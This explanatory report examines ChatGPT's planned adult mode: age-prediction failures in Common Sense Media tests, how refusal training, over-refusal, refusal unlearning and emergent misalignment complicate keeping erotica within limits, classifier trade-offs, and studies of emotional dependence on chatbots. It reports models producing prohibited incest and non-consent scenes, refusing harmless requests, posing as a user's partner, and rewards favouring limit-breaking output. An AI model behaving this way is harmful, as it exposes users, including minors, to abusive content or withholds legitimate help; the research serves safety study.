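Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested both. Its researchers had already run a set of prompts on teenagers' accounts between 13 July and 17 August 2026. They ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000. The teenagers' accounts were registered with ages from 13 to 17, and some were linked to a parent's account. The researchers also used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT never asked the testers to prove an age.

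Common Sense Media reports that the limits on explicit sexual content worked on the teenagers' accounts, where ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch. It was less consistent when a prompt assumed a relationship without asking for one. For example, when asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the user's partner.

Other protections did worse. Psychiatrists had picked out 201 mental health prompts that called for a referral to help. The share of responses that gave one fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent, and the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent. But responses became more likely to suggest talking to a trusted adult. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must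 be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked that long.

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The comparison between the two periods is weaker evidence than the individual failures, because OpenAI changed the models as well as the settings. It replaced the default models during the first period and released Astra during the second. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, and says that the funders have no control over the findings.

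The test most relevant to adult mode used the accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers behaved like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and needing a lift from their parents. Some said they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, sometimes giving the correct age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen experience.

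That is hard to reconcile with a system that misses only 12 percent of minors. If these accounts had been typical, and the software's mistakes on them independent, the chance of missing all three would have been less than 1 in 500. The software may have missed them because it relies on patterns that take longer than a week to appear, or because it does much worse with teenagers who claim to be adults than with minors in general. The testers were adults imitating teenagers on a few accounts in the San Francisco area, so the result can't be used to estimate a new error rate. It does show that a false age at sign-up can work for at least a week, even if the user then tells ChatGPT the truth.

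OpenAI could fix part of this without improving its age predictions. If a user writes that they are 13, ChatGPT could apply the teen limits at once and ask for proof of age before removing them. This would also restrict a few adults who were joking or writing dialogue for a child character, but they could prove their age by sending Persona a selfie. For erotica, the rule would be an easy second safeguard to add, but it wouldn't stop teenagers who avoid mentioning their age.

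Common Sense Media went further and recommended that OpenAI treat everyone as underage until they prove otherwise. That would require hundreds of millions of adults to send a selfie or an ID to keep the access they already have to ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI could have required this proof for adult mode from the start, using a check it already had, and only adults who wanted erotica would have had to provide it. Most of the minors whom age prediction missed would then have needed an adult's help or account to get in.

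## Whether a model trained to refuse can write erotica within limits

Age checks would have controlled who could use adult mode, but OpenAI also had to control what ChatGPT wrote in it. According to press reports in March 2026, the company hadn't managed to do that.

Engineers found it harder than expected to make models built to avoid sexual content produce it reliably, according to The Next Web's summary of what two people told the Financial Times. When the engineers used datasets that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Axios says these problems came up in testing. The Wall Street Journal had already reported similar problems with scenes of non-consent and child sexual abuse, according to The Decoder.

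The reports don't say which model was used, how large the datasets were, or how often the unwanted scenes appeared. OpenAI has published no technical account of adult mode, so any explanation of what went wrong is an inference from research on other models and from OpenAI's general writing about its training.

ChatGPT reportedly refused to write erotica that it was supposed to allow, and also produced scenes that should have been blocked. Research on refusal training suggests how one model could do both.

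### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually train a model to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a scoring system based on human judgements or written rules rewards the better ones.

OpenAI described its method in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI assigns each safety-related request to a category, one of which is "Erotic", and has a written policy for each category. It makes its training examples as follows:

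1. Engineers give a reasoning model the request together with the policy, and tell it to consult the policy before answering.
2. They record its reasoning and its answer, and a judge model that can see the policy discards unsafe answers.
3. They train the new model on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

During reinforcement learning, each response gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two scores.

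In principle, OpenAI could adapt the model by rewriting the "Erotic" policy, generating new examples and training again, but the reward could favour scenes that break the new limits. In an invented example, a polite refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.2. A scene that gives the user everything they asked for but strays slightly over the line scores 0.6 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6. Training would then favour the scene. That may be acceptable if the scene is only a little too graphic, but not if it hints that a character is a child. OpenAI would have to score every scene with such a hint at zero, and the scoring model would have to detect the hint.

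OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge its own output instead of the user's apparent intent, which improved on plain refusal training. An older model, o3, had given opposite responses to two requests for the same information because one sounded more malicious. On a test of about 9,000 requests, including erotic ones, GPT-5 was safer than o3 in every category. However, the policy at the time banned most erotica, so GPT-5 could pass without writing anything close to the limit of what was allowed. Adult mode would have had to write right up to that limit.

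### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

Models often learn to refuse more than their developers intended, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to "kill a python process". The question is about stopping a program, but a model that has learned to react to the word "kill" may treat it as violent.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how this happens in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took harmful requests from a training set and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Meta's open model Llama 3 refused about 4 percent of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on the harmful originals paired with refusals, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones. It refused 71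 percent even when general harmless examples carried 80 percent of the weight in training. The model had learned to refuse in response to the harmless parts of the original requests as well as the harmful parts.

Sexual content is probably more prone to this than burglary. If a developer trains a model for years to decline explicit scenes, the model learns to refuse explicit language itself. Adult mode required the model to stop refusing scenes between consenting adults but keep refusing prohibited sexual content, above all anything involving minors or non-consent, even though the two kinds of scene share most of their vocabulary.

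A half-successful attempt might produce a model that behaves like the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025), which compared DeepSeek-V3 with its rivals, found that it took part in one sexual role-play but refused another that was equally explicit. The Financial Times' sources may have meant something similar when they spoke of reliability. A paying adult would find it frustrating if ChatGPT agreed to a scene and then refused to continue halfway through.

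Xue and colleagues reduced needless refusals by replacing about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that closely resembled the harmful ones. The Llama model's refusals fell from 96 percent to 1 percent on a set of school maths problems, and from nearly 100 percent to 59 percent on harmless requests that sound dangerous. But on one test, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.4 to 8 percent. For erotica, the equivalent examples would be lawful scenes that closely resemble prohibited ones, so OpenAI would be teaching the model to comply in the cases where a mistake would be worst.

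A model can refuse fewer harmless requests without giving more unsafe answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two error rates. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8 percent of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 percent of harmful ones. Airavata-7B did worse on both, at 41 and 12 percent. Careful training can evidently reduce both errors. However, the audit used single requests rather than long scenes, and the two models that judged the answers often disagreed about which ones were harmful. OpenAI would have faced the same disagreement when grading erotica.

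### What else comes loose

Training a model to stop refusing on one subject may also make it refuse less on others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested this on two small open models in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They collected a model's own refusals on one subject and trained it to make those refusals less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. They then measured refusals on seven subjects. The table gives some of the results for one model, Mistral-7B. Higher scores mean more refusals.

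| Subject tested | Original model | After removing cybersecurity refusals | After removing "safety" refusals | Same, with refusals on other subjects kept in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 70 |
| "Safety" (a broad mix of dangerous requests) | 94 | 64 | 37 | 41 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 57 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Removing the cybersecurity refusals had little effect on refusals about bias or privacy but weakened those about "safety". Removing the "safety" refusals weakened refusals on every subject in the table. Mushtaq and colleagues found that refusals tended to weaken together on subjects that the model represents similarly internally. Mixing examples of refusals on the other subjects into the training fully restored refusals about cybersecurity but only partly restored those about bias. With ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers instead,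 the same remedy brought refusals about bias back to 96.

The experiment did not try to unlock erotica, and its seven-billion-parameter model is far smaller than ChatGPT. But if overlap between subjects drives the effect, it would probably be strong for erotica, because lawful and prohibited sex scenes are so similar. OpenAI would have needed many examples of refusals to requests just beyond the new limit, and people or models would have had to write and check them.

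A simpler explanation for the incest and bestiality is that collections of erotica from the internet contain a lot of taboo material, and a model trained on them will learn to write it. The Next Web's wording fits this explanation slightly better, since it links the unwanted scenes to the datasets. If that was the cause, OpenAI could have cleaned the data. But if the model had learned these themes in pretraining and refusal training had only suppressed them, training it on clean erotica could still have brought them back.

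Some research points to a more alarming possibility, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the original 2025 finding that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. So the apparent purpose of the examples matters, and plainly lawful fiction about adults should be much less risky than data that looks malicious.

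The effect is also less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that results could depend on details as trivial as the length of the training responses. It therefore seems unlikely that erotica would have turned ChatGPT malicious. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates emergent misalignment from a weakening of refusals, which even small amounts of harmless training data can cause. That weakening, which requires no change in the model's character, is the more likely danger for adult mode.

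### Why the line is hard to draw in a story

OpenAI could not train a model to respect limits on erotica until someone had written those limits down. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a way of teaching models to turn harmful requests into safer ones, includes a set of rules for explicit content. The rules separately exclude hidden observation, grooming, trafficking, animals and fabricated scenes about real people, among others. They are stricter than adult mode would have been, since they also require the model to avoid an erotic tone, but they show how much detail a phrase like "erotica within limits" leaves out.

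Writers usually name an animal or a celebrity in the text, but novelists seldom state characters' ages in love scenes. A character described as a student could be 16 or 22. If ChatGPT refused every scene that didn't state an adult age, it would block a lot of ordinary romance, but if it refused only when the text stated an age under 18, it would write scenes that any reader would understand to be about a child. OpenAI would have needed a rule based on what reasonable readers infer about a character's age, which they can disagree about.

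Consent is also hard to judge in fiction. An adult character may pretend to resist as part of a game of dominance that both partners agreed to, or may say yes out of fear. A serious novel may describe a rape to show what it does to the victim. ChatGPT would have had to judge what the characters wanted and what the scene was for, even though the user might not have decided those things.

Both can also change during a role-play that lasts for hours. A detail early in the story may alter the meaning of a scene two hundred messages later. A classifier that reads only the latest message will miss this, and one that rereads the whole conversation each time costs more to run. The model may also introduce the change, as sometimes happened in the role-playing game of 2021.

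A model must also recognise requests that merely mention sex. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that apply whatever policy a developer gives them, lists legitimate examples such as discussion prompts about intimacy for therapy sessions, age-gate wording for a fan-fiction site, and a sensual scene between adults that stops short of pornography.

Incest and bestiality, the reported problem areas, are crimes in many places, but a story about them isn't automatically illegal. Some of the "illegal" material in the press reports may have been legal to write, but OpenAI didn't want to be associated with it. The company could have made the engineering easier by allowing more of this material, but it would have received worse press.

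### The remedies and their costs

Developers can remove unwanted material before training. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that the makers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0, and that people who wanted to make such images found that version unhelpful. Text is harder to filter. A filter for incest would catch *Oedipus Rex*, court reports and survivors' memoirs, and a model that had never read about abuse would be worse at helping a victim. The model might also still write a prohibited scene by combining subjects it needs to know about separately, such as sex and family life. Filtering only the erotica used for fine-tuning would take much less work, but the model would still have learned from everything it read before then.

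OpenAI could have built a separate model for adults who turned the setting on, which would have kept any loosening of refusals out of the ChatGPT that teenagers and businesses use. But the loosening might not have been limited to sex, so OpenAI would have had to test the separate model on suicide, weapons and every other risky subject, and retest it with each release. That would have been a lot of work for a feature that investors thought had little upside.

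A single model with rules that depend on the user's age would be cheaper. OpenAI already uses this approach to add restrictions in ChatGPT for Teens. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) takes the teen version as proof that the company can switch harmful features off at will. But adding restrictions is easier than relaxing them. Little harm follows if stricter rules spill over and a teenager can't get help with a tame love poem, whereas relaxing the rules for erotica could also lead the model to write a scene of abuse.

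The model still makes some errors under all of these options, so OpenAI would very probably have added classifiers, which also make mistakes but are easier to update than the chatbot.

### A classifier at ChatGPT's scale

The table compares two classifier settings for a hypothetical week in which adults have 10 million erotic chats. In 1 percent of these, the user seeks prohibited content or the chat drifts into it. Every input is invented, because OpenAI has published no such figures for text.

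| | Moderate setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited chats | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share the classifier catches | 95% | 99% |
| Share of permitted chats it wrongly blocks | 1% | 5% |
| Prohibited chats missed | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Permitted chats blocked | 99,000 | 495,000 |
| Share of blocked chats that were really prohibited | 49% | 17% |

At the moderate setting, the classifier is right in about 99 percent of chats, but half of the chats it blocks are permitted, because permitted chats outnumber prohibited ones by 99 to 1. The strict setting blocks 4,000 more prohibited chats a week than the moderate one, but it also blocks nearly 400,000 more permitted chats.

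If the model itself refused nine in ten prohibited requests, and the moderate classifier caught 95 percent of the rest, 500 a week would still get through. This assumes that the two fail independently. A story in which a character's age is ambiguous is likely to get past both, so the true number would be higher.

People could review the blocked chats. At two minutes each, the 194,000 alarms at the moderate setting would require about 160 full-time reviewers. They would be reading sexual fantasies that most users would have assumed were private.

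On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for a related task, detecting child sexual abuse in images. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Human reviewers at one early partner, fal, confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence alarms.

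Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61 percent of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 85 to 90 percent for other racial groups. At a catch rate of 61 percent, the classifier in the example above would miss about 39,000 prohibited chats a week instead of 5,000. An average can hide a failure like that, and a text classifier might, for example, miss more prohibited stories in less common languages.

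Companies can check uploaded pictures against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but they have no fingerprint for a scene that ChatGPT has just written. Missing such a scene does a different and usually smaller harm than missing a photograph, though, because no child is abused to produce it.

How much a false alarm harms a user depends on the penalty. Along with the classifier, OpenAI introduced warnings for people who use ChatGPT to look for abusive material. The company deletes the conversation and suspends the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. Those penalties suit someone looking for images of abuse. If adult mode had used the same penalties, the moderate classifier would have locked out tens of thousands of people a week over lawful stories.

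### What standard rival chatbots meet

Other chatbots write erotica, which is good evidence that a language model can learn to do it. That makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's engineers couldn't get ChatGPT to write a sex scene at all. But it is only weak evidence that anyone can keep a model's erotica within limits.

The record of companies that allowed sexual content is poor. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok produced illegal child sexual abuse material when users asked for it, and that users could still make sexualised images of people without consent after a safety patch. The art platform Civitai had to add measures to detect and remove sexual images of children, according to Fortune (2025). Both cases concern images, and text-only services may do better. But a small service can look safer than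 it is because fewer people test it.

Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it and decide what to block, if anything. A hobbyist who gets an unwanted scene can delete it and try again without attracting press coverage, but the same scene from ChatGPT could lead to a news story or a lawsuit.

OpenAI was therefore attempting something harder than its rivals had done, and its difficulties don't show that the task is impossible. It trains models on written policies, which suits a rule with many exceptions, and its models have become much more capable since March 2026. With enough work it could probably have matched or beaten any rival's error rate. It could not have eliminated errors, so someone at the company would have had to decide how many prohibited scenes a week were acceptable, and perhaps defend that number in public.

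No one outside OpenAI can tell how close it came to a model that could write erotica within limits. The model card for its image classifier is a useful precedent, since Rodriguez and colleagues note that other makers of such tools publish nothing comparable. A similar document for erotic text would show how often the system catches each kind of prohibited scene, how often it blocks lawful stories, and how both rates change as a conversation gets longer.

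## Whether erotic and romantic chats make people dependent

Adult mode could have harmed users by making them emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, even if the chatbot had never written a prohibited scene. The Expert Council warned of this in January 2026, and in March OpenAI said it didn't have enough evidence to judge. It is fairly clear that chatbots can foster mild dependence in some people, but hardly any of the research shows whether erotica makes this worse. Nobody knows how often people who were well to begin with come to serious harm.

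### What counts as dependence

Attachment to a chatbot counts as emotional dependence only if it harms the user. Someone who talks to a chatbot boyfriend every evening, enjoys it and still sees friends is attached but not dependent in this sense.

Most measures capture attachment better than harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores emotional dependence from 1 to 5, based on how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they feel they need it. It uses a separate questionnaire for compulsive use and its consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more severe form of dependence that involves craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception.

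Many dependence scales come from research on smartphones or social media, and some may not separate emotional dependence from practical dependence, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. A consultant who panics when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline might get a high score without feeling any affection for it. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) sorted users of companion chatbots into groups and found that "Fulfilled Dependent Users", who seem content, scored about as high on problematic use as a group of lonely users. So a rise of a few points on one of these scales is not a diagnosis, and two studies that both report "dependence" may have measured different things.

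### How it could develop

Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody and starts an erotic role-play with a chatbot. It replies immediately at any hour, and its attention never varies. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who have tried emotional support from an AI tend to return to it because friends are less reliable. The chatbot also agrees with her. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes a romantic chatbot as consistently affirming and affectionate, without the conflicts and competing needs of a human partner. If her chatbot has a memory, it can ask the next day how her job interview went.

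Sexual pleasure gives her another reason to come back. She can ask for exactly the scene she wants, including things she might be embarrassed to tell a partner. But she doesn't meet anyone on the evenings she spends in the chat. After a few months she may have fewer people to turn to than she otherwise would, and need the chatbot more.

Some companion apps add features that encourage dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes how they may reward frequent use with new abilities or make the chatbot act as though it needs the user to check on it daily. No report suggests that OpenAI planned anything similar for adult mode, and the company's Model Spec discouraged language that makes users emotionally reliant.

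Another explanation is that she was already lonely, and that her loneliness explains both the chats and what happened to her afterwards. In surveys, people with problematic chatbot use tend to report more loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that surveys taken at a single point in time cannot show whether the distress came before or after the chatbot use.

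Both accounts can be true of the same person. A meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues, which the scoping review cites, found links between loneliness and chatbot use in both directions. To separate the two directions, researchers need to assign chatbots at random, so that lonely people are equally common in every group.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI first studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT because of how testers responded to its advanced voice mode. In 2024, outside testers thanked the voice mode more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, according to The New York Times. OpenAI then worked with the MIT Media Lab to run a trial and analyse how people were already using ChatGPT.

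In the trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned participants to talk about anything they liked, respond to a personal prompt each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or respond to an impersonal one.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to longer or shorter use. Participants who were growing attached may have talked more as a result. Usage was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and less than 28 minutes for the heaviest user, well below the length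 of a long evening of role-play.

The differences between the experimental groups were small. With time spent held constant, people using text finished about 0.1 points higher on the five-point dependence scale than people using either of the two voices. Adult mode was to be text only at launch. Starting without voice may have been sensible for other reasons, but this trial gives no reason to think it would have reduced dependence.

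Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but slightly less dependence. This counts against the idea that users become more dependent as the subject gets more intimate. But the personal conversations covered topics like gratitude, not sex, and the difference in dependence disappeared among people who talked for longer.

Average loneliness and socialising both fell a little during the month. The study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. The holidays or the season could have caused both.

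### What OpenAI found among its users

In the companion analysis of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to detect signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support in more than three million conversations, so that no person had to read them. The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses. "Power users", who had at some point been among the day's top 1,000 users of advanced voice mode, gave 1,743 of the responses, and the rest came from a random selection of people who used the mode.

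Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small number accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel upset when its voice or personality changed, although only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Respondents chose to take part, and the analysis provides little information about people who only typed.

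In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* treated these figures, together with those for users who showed signs of planning suicide, as evidence of a problem affecting millions.

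The estimate could be much too high or much too low. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary users, two-thirds of the 0.15 percent would be false alarms, unless the company corrected for them. The software would also miss people who are badly dependent but never say so in a chat. A weekly figure doesn't show how many people go through a period of dependence over a year, and OpenAI has not said how many of the people it flagged were having romantic or sexual conversations.

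OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 handled these users better after an update. In its automated tests of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that followed its rules rose from 50 to 97 percent, but the tests did not measure users' attachment. The clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

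The best causal evidence comes from a British study by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one of Meta's open models to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user, behaviour the researchers call relationship-seeking. The study had 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the British population, each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

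Researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. The table shows how much each change moved participants' average ratings on scales of 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
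| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel driven to play long after he stops enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues found a weak version of this separation. In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, and by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet people with a warm chatbot felt sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold one, by 6 points on average, and that difference grew over the month.

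Twenty-three percent of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, so it does not measure how many people became dependent because of warmth. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional matters, the estimate was one for every 11.

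These are early signs of dependence, not a disorder. Four weeks with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed emotional matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Most of that gap may be because the political conversations did people some good. Participants who talked about emotions for a month were no worse off than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, though people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

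Letting the chatbot remember earlier chats barely affected people's attachment to it, perhaps because warm versions seemed personal even without a memory. Attachment was highest at a moderate level of warmth, because the warmest version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. In October 2025, Altman promised a ChatGPT that could act like a friend, and on this evidence a slightly friendlier chatbot might increase attachment even without erotica.

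Personal conversations increased reliance in the British trial and slightly reduced dependence in the American one, but the trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared personal topics with politics, while Fang and colleagues compared them with whatever people chose to discuss. The British measure of reliance also included acting on the chatbot's advice, which people are more likely to do about personal matters than about politics.

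### Whether chatbots replace other people

Dependence is most harmful if it makes people lose their other relationships. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at first tended to use them more for companionship a year later, including those who had not originally come for company.

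Heavier users at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship). People who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Combined, the two links amount to a very small effect on well-being, about −0.02. The researchers measured time with other people only at the follow-up, when they also measured well-being, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot reduced people's time with others or whether people used it because they already had less company. Almost two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers had recruited them.

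An experiment on ordinary ChatGPT use gives better evidence that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend together. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI.

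The drop in loneliness was small and only moderately certain, and participants knew what they had given up, so some may have made an effort to go out. But 84 percent had used AI mainly for productivity, asking ChatGPT for help they might have sought from a colleague or friend. A chatbot can evidently replace human company even when people don't use it as a companion, which makes it harder to blame romantic or sexual chats when a heavy user becomes isolated.

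### Findings of benefit

Studies also find that chatbots comfort people, and those findings deserve the same scrutiny. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which users of the companion app Replika reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. It also cites the team's earlier experiments, which found that AI companions can reduce loneliness. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large survey of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions reported higher well-being, and the link was strongest among the loneliest.

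Sexual and romantic role-play may have benefits of its own. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) quotes Character.AI users who act out situations that once triggered a mental health crisis, because nobody can get hurt in the chat. An adult with little sexual experience, or with a history of abuse, might value the same safety. The quotes are self-reports from a forum, though, and people harmed by the chats might have stopped posting there.

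The good and bad results are compatible, because relief seems to come quickly and any harm later. A chat may ease someone's loneliness for a night without reducing it over a month. In the British trial, people felt happier after talking to a warm chatbot, but the boost faded over the month and did not improve their mental health. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey, found no sign that companionship from chatbots made up for a lack of support from other people.

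Chatbots very probably can foster mild dependence. Two large experiments using different methods found effects on attachment or on time spent with other people, and the suspected mechanism and users' accounts are consistent with these findings. Severe dependence also exists, but it is rare by OpenAI's count, and no experiment has shown that a chatbot caused it.

### Whether erotica adds to it

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned adults to chats with or without explicit content, and research on romantic chatbots is almost entirely observational. This supports OpenAI's statement in March 2026 that there was too little evidence on erotic chats, even though evidence on chatbots in general was growing quickly.

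Existing studies of companion apps can't show whether erotic and romantic chats make people dependent, because intimacy is so common on those apps. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found that only 5 percent of the popular Character.AI characters it examined had descriptions that were clearly not intimate. Studies of people who use these apps therefore mix those who want sex, romance, a story or someone to talk to. In the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, only 3 to 4 percent of participants described their chatbots as romantic or intimate partners, too few to analyse separately.

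*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that users who described getting hooked on sexual chats were drawn by the endless variety and by getting exactly what they asked for. The paper treats sexual use as something people may do within other patterns of addiction, such as escaping into role-play or treating the chatbot as a companion, rather than as a separate type. If that is right, removing the explicit scenes would leave much of the problem in place.

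The closest thing to an experiment on erotica was unplanned. Replika let subscribers have sexual role-play with their AI companions, and roughly half its users were in a romantic relationship with one. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

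Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The share of the forum's posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 percent, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which cites a working paper from Harvard Business School. On 24 March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

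This evidence is useful because users' distress did not cause the Italian order, so the rise in such posts is unlikely to reflect only who chooses to use Replika. But the figures count posts, and a few very upset people can write many of them. Even after the rise, fewer than 1 in 150 posts were about mental health.

It is also unclear what Replika users were mourning, because their companions refused erotic chat and also seemed to have changed personality. De Freitas and colleagues argue that users felt they had lost the companion they knew. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes similar grief after other changes to companion apps, and Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study that found it after personality updates. ChatGPT users mourned GPT-4o in 2025 even though OpenAI had not taken away any erotica. The Replika episode therefore shows that attached people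 suffer when a company changes their chatbot, but not that erotica made them attached.

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The researchers found these volunteers on Replika forums, where devoted users gather, so the survey shows how strong the bond can become but provides little evidence of how common such strong bonds are.

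The episode was a warning to OpenAI about withdrawing a feature as well as launching one. If the company had released adult mode in December 2025 and shut it down in March, it might have put many more people through what Replika's users experienced. That risk was a good reason to settle the question before launch.

Erotica would probably make some users more dependent, since sexual reward is a strong reason to return and a continuing partner adds another. But it could also have the opposite effect, because a user who wanted one erotic story might read it and log off, while a sympathetic, nonsexual companion might keep the same person talking for hours. The warmest chatbot in the British trial was less appealing than a moderately warm one, so greater intensity does not always increase attachment. For now, the council's warning about erotica is based on a plausible mechanism and clinical judgement.

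### Who comes to harm

Large surveys show that many people use chatbots as companions, but not that this harms people who were previously well. In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which it conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and that these people were lonelier than the rest. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

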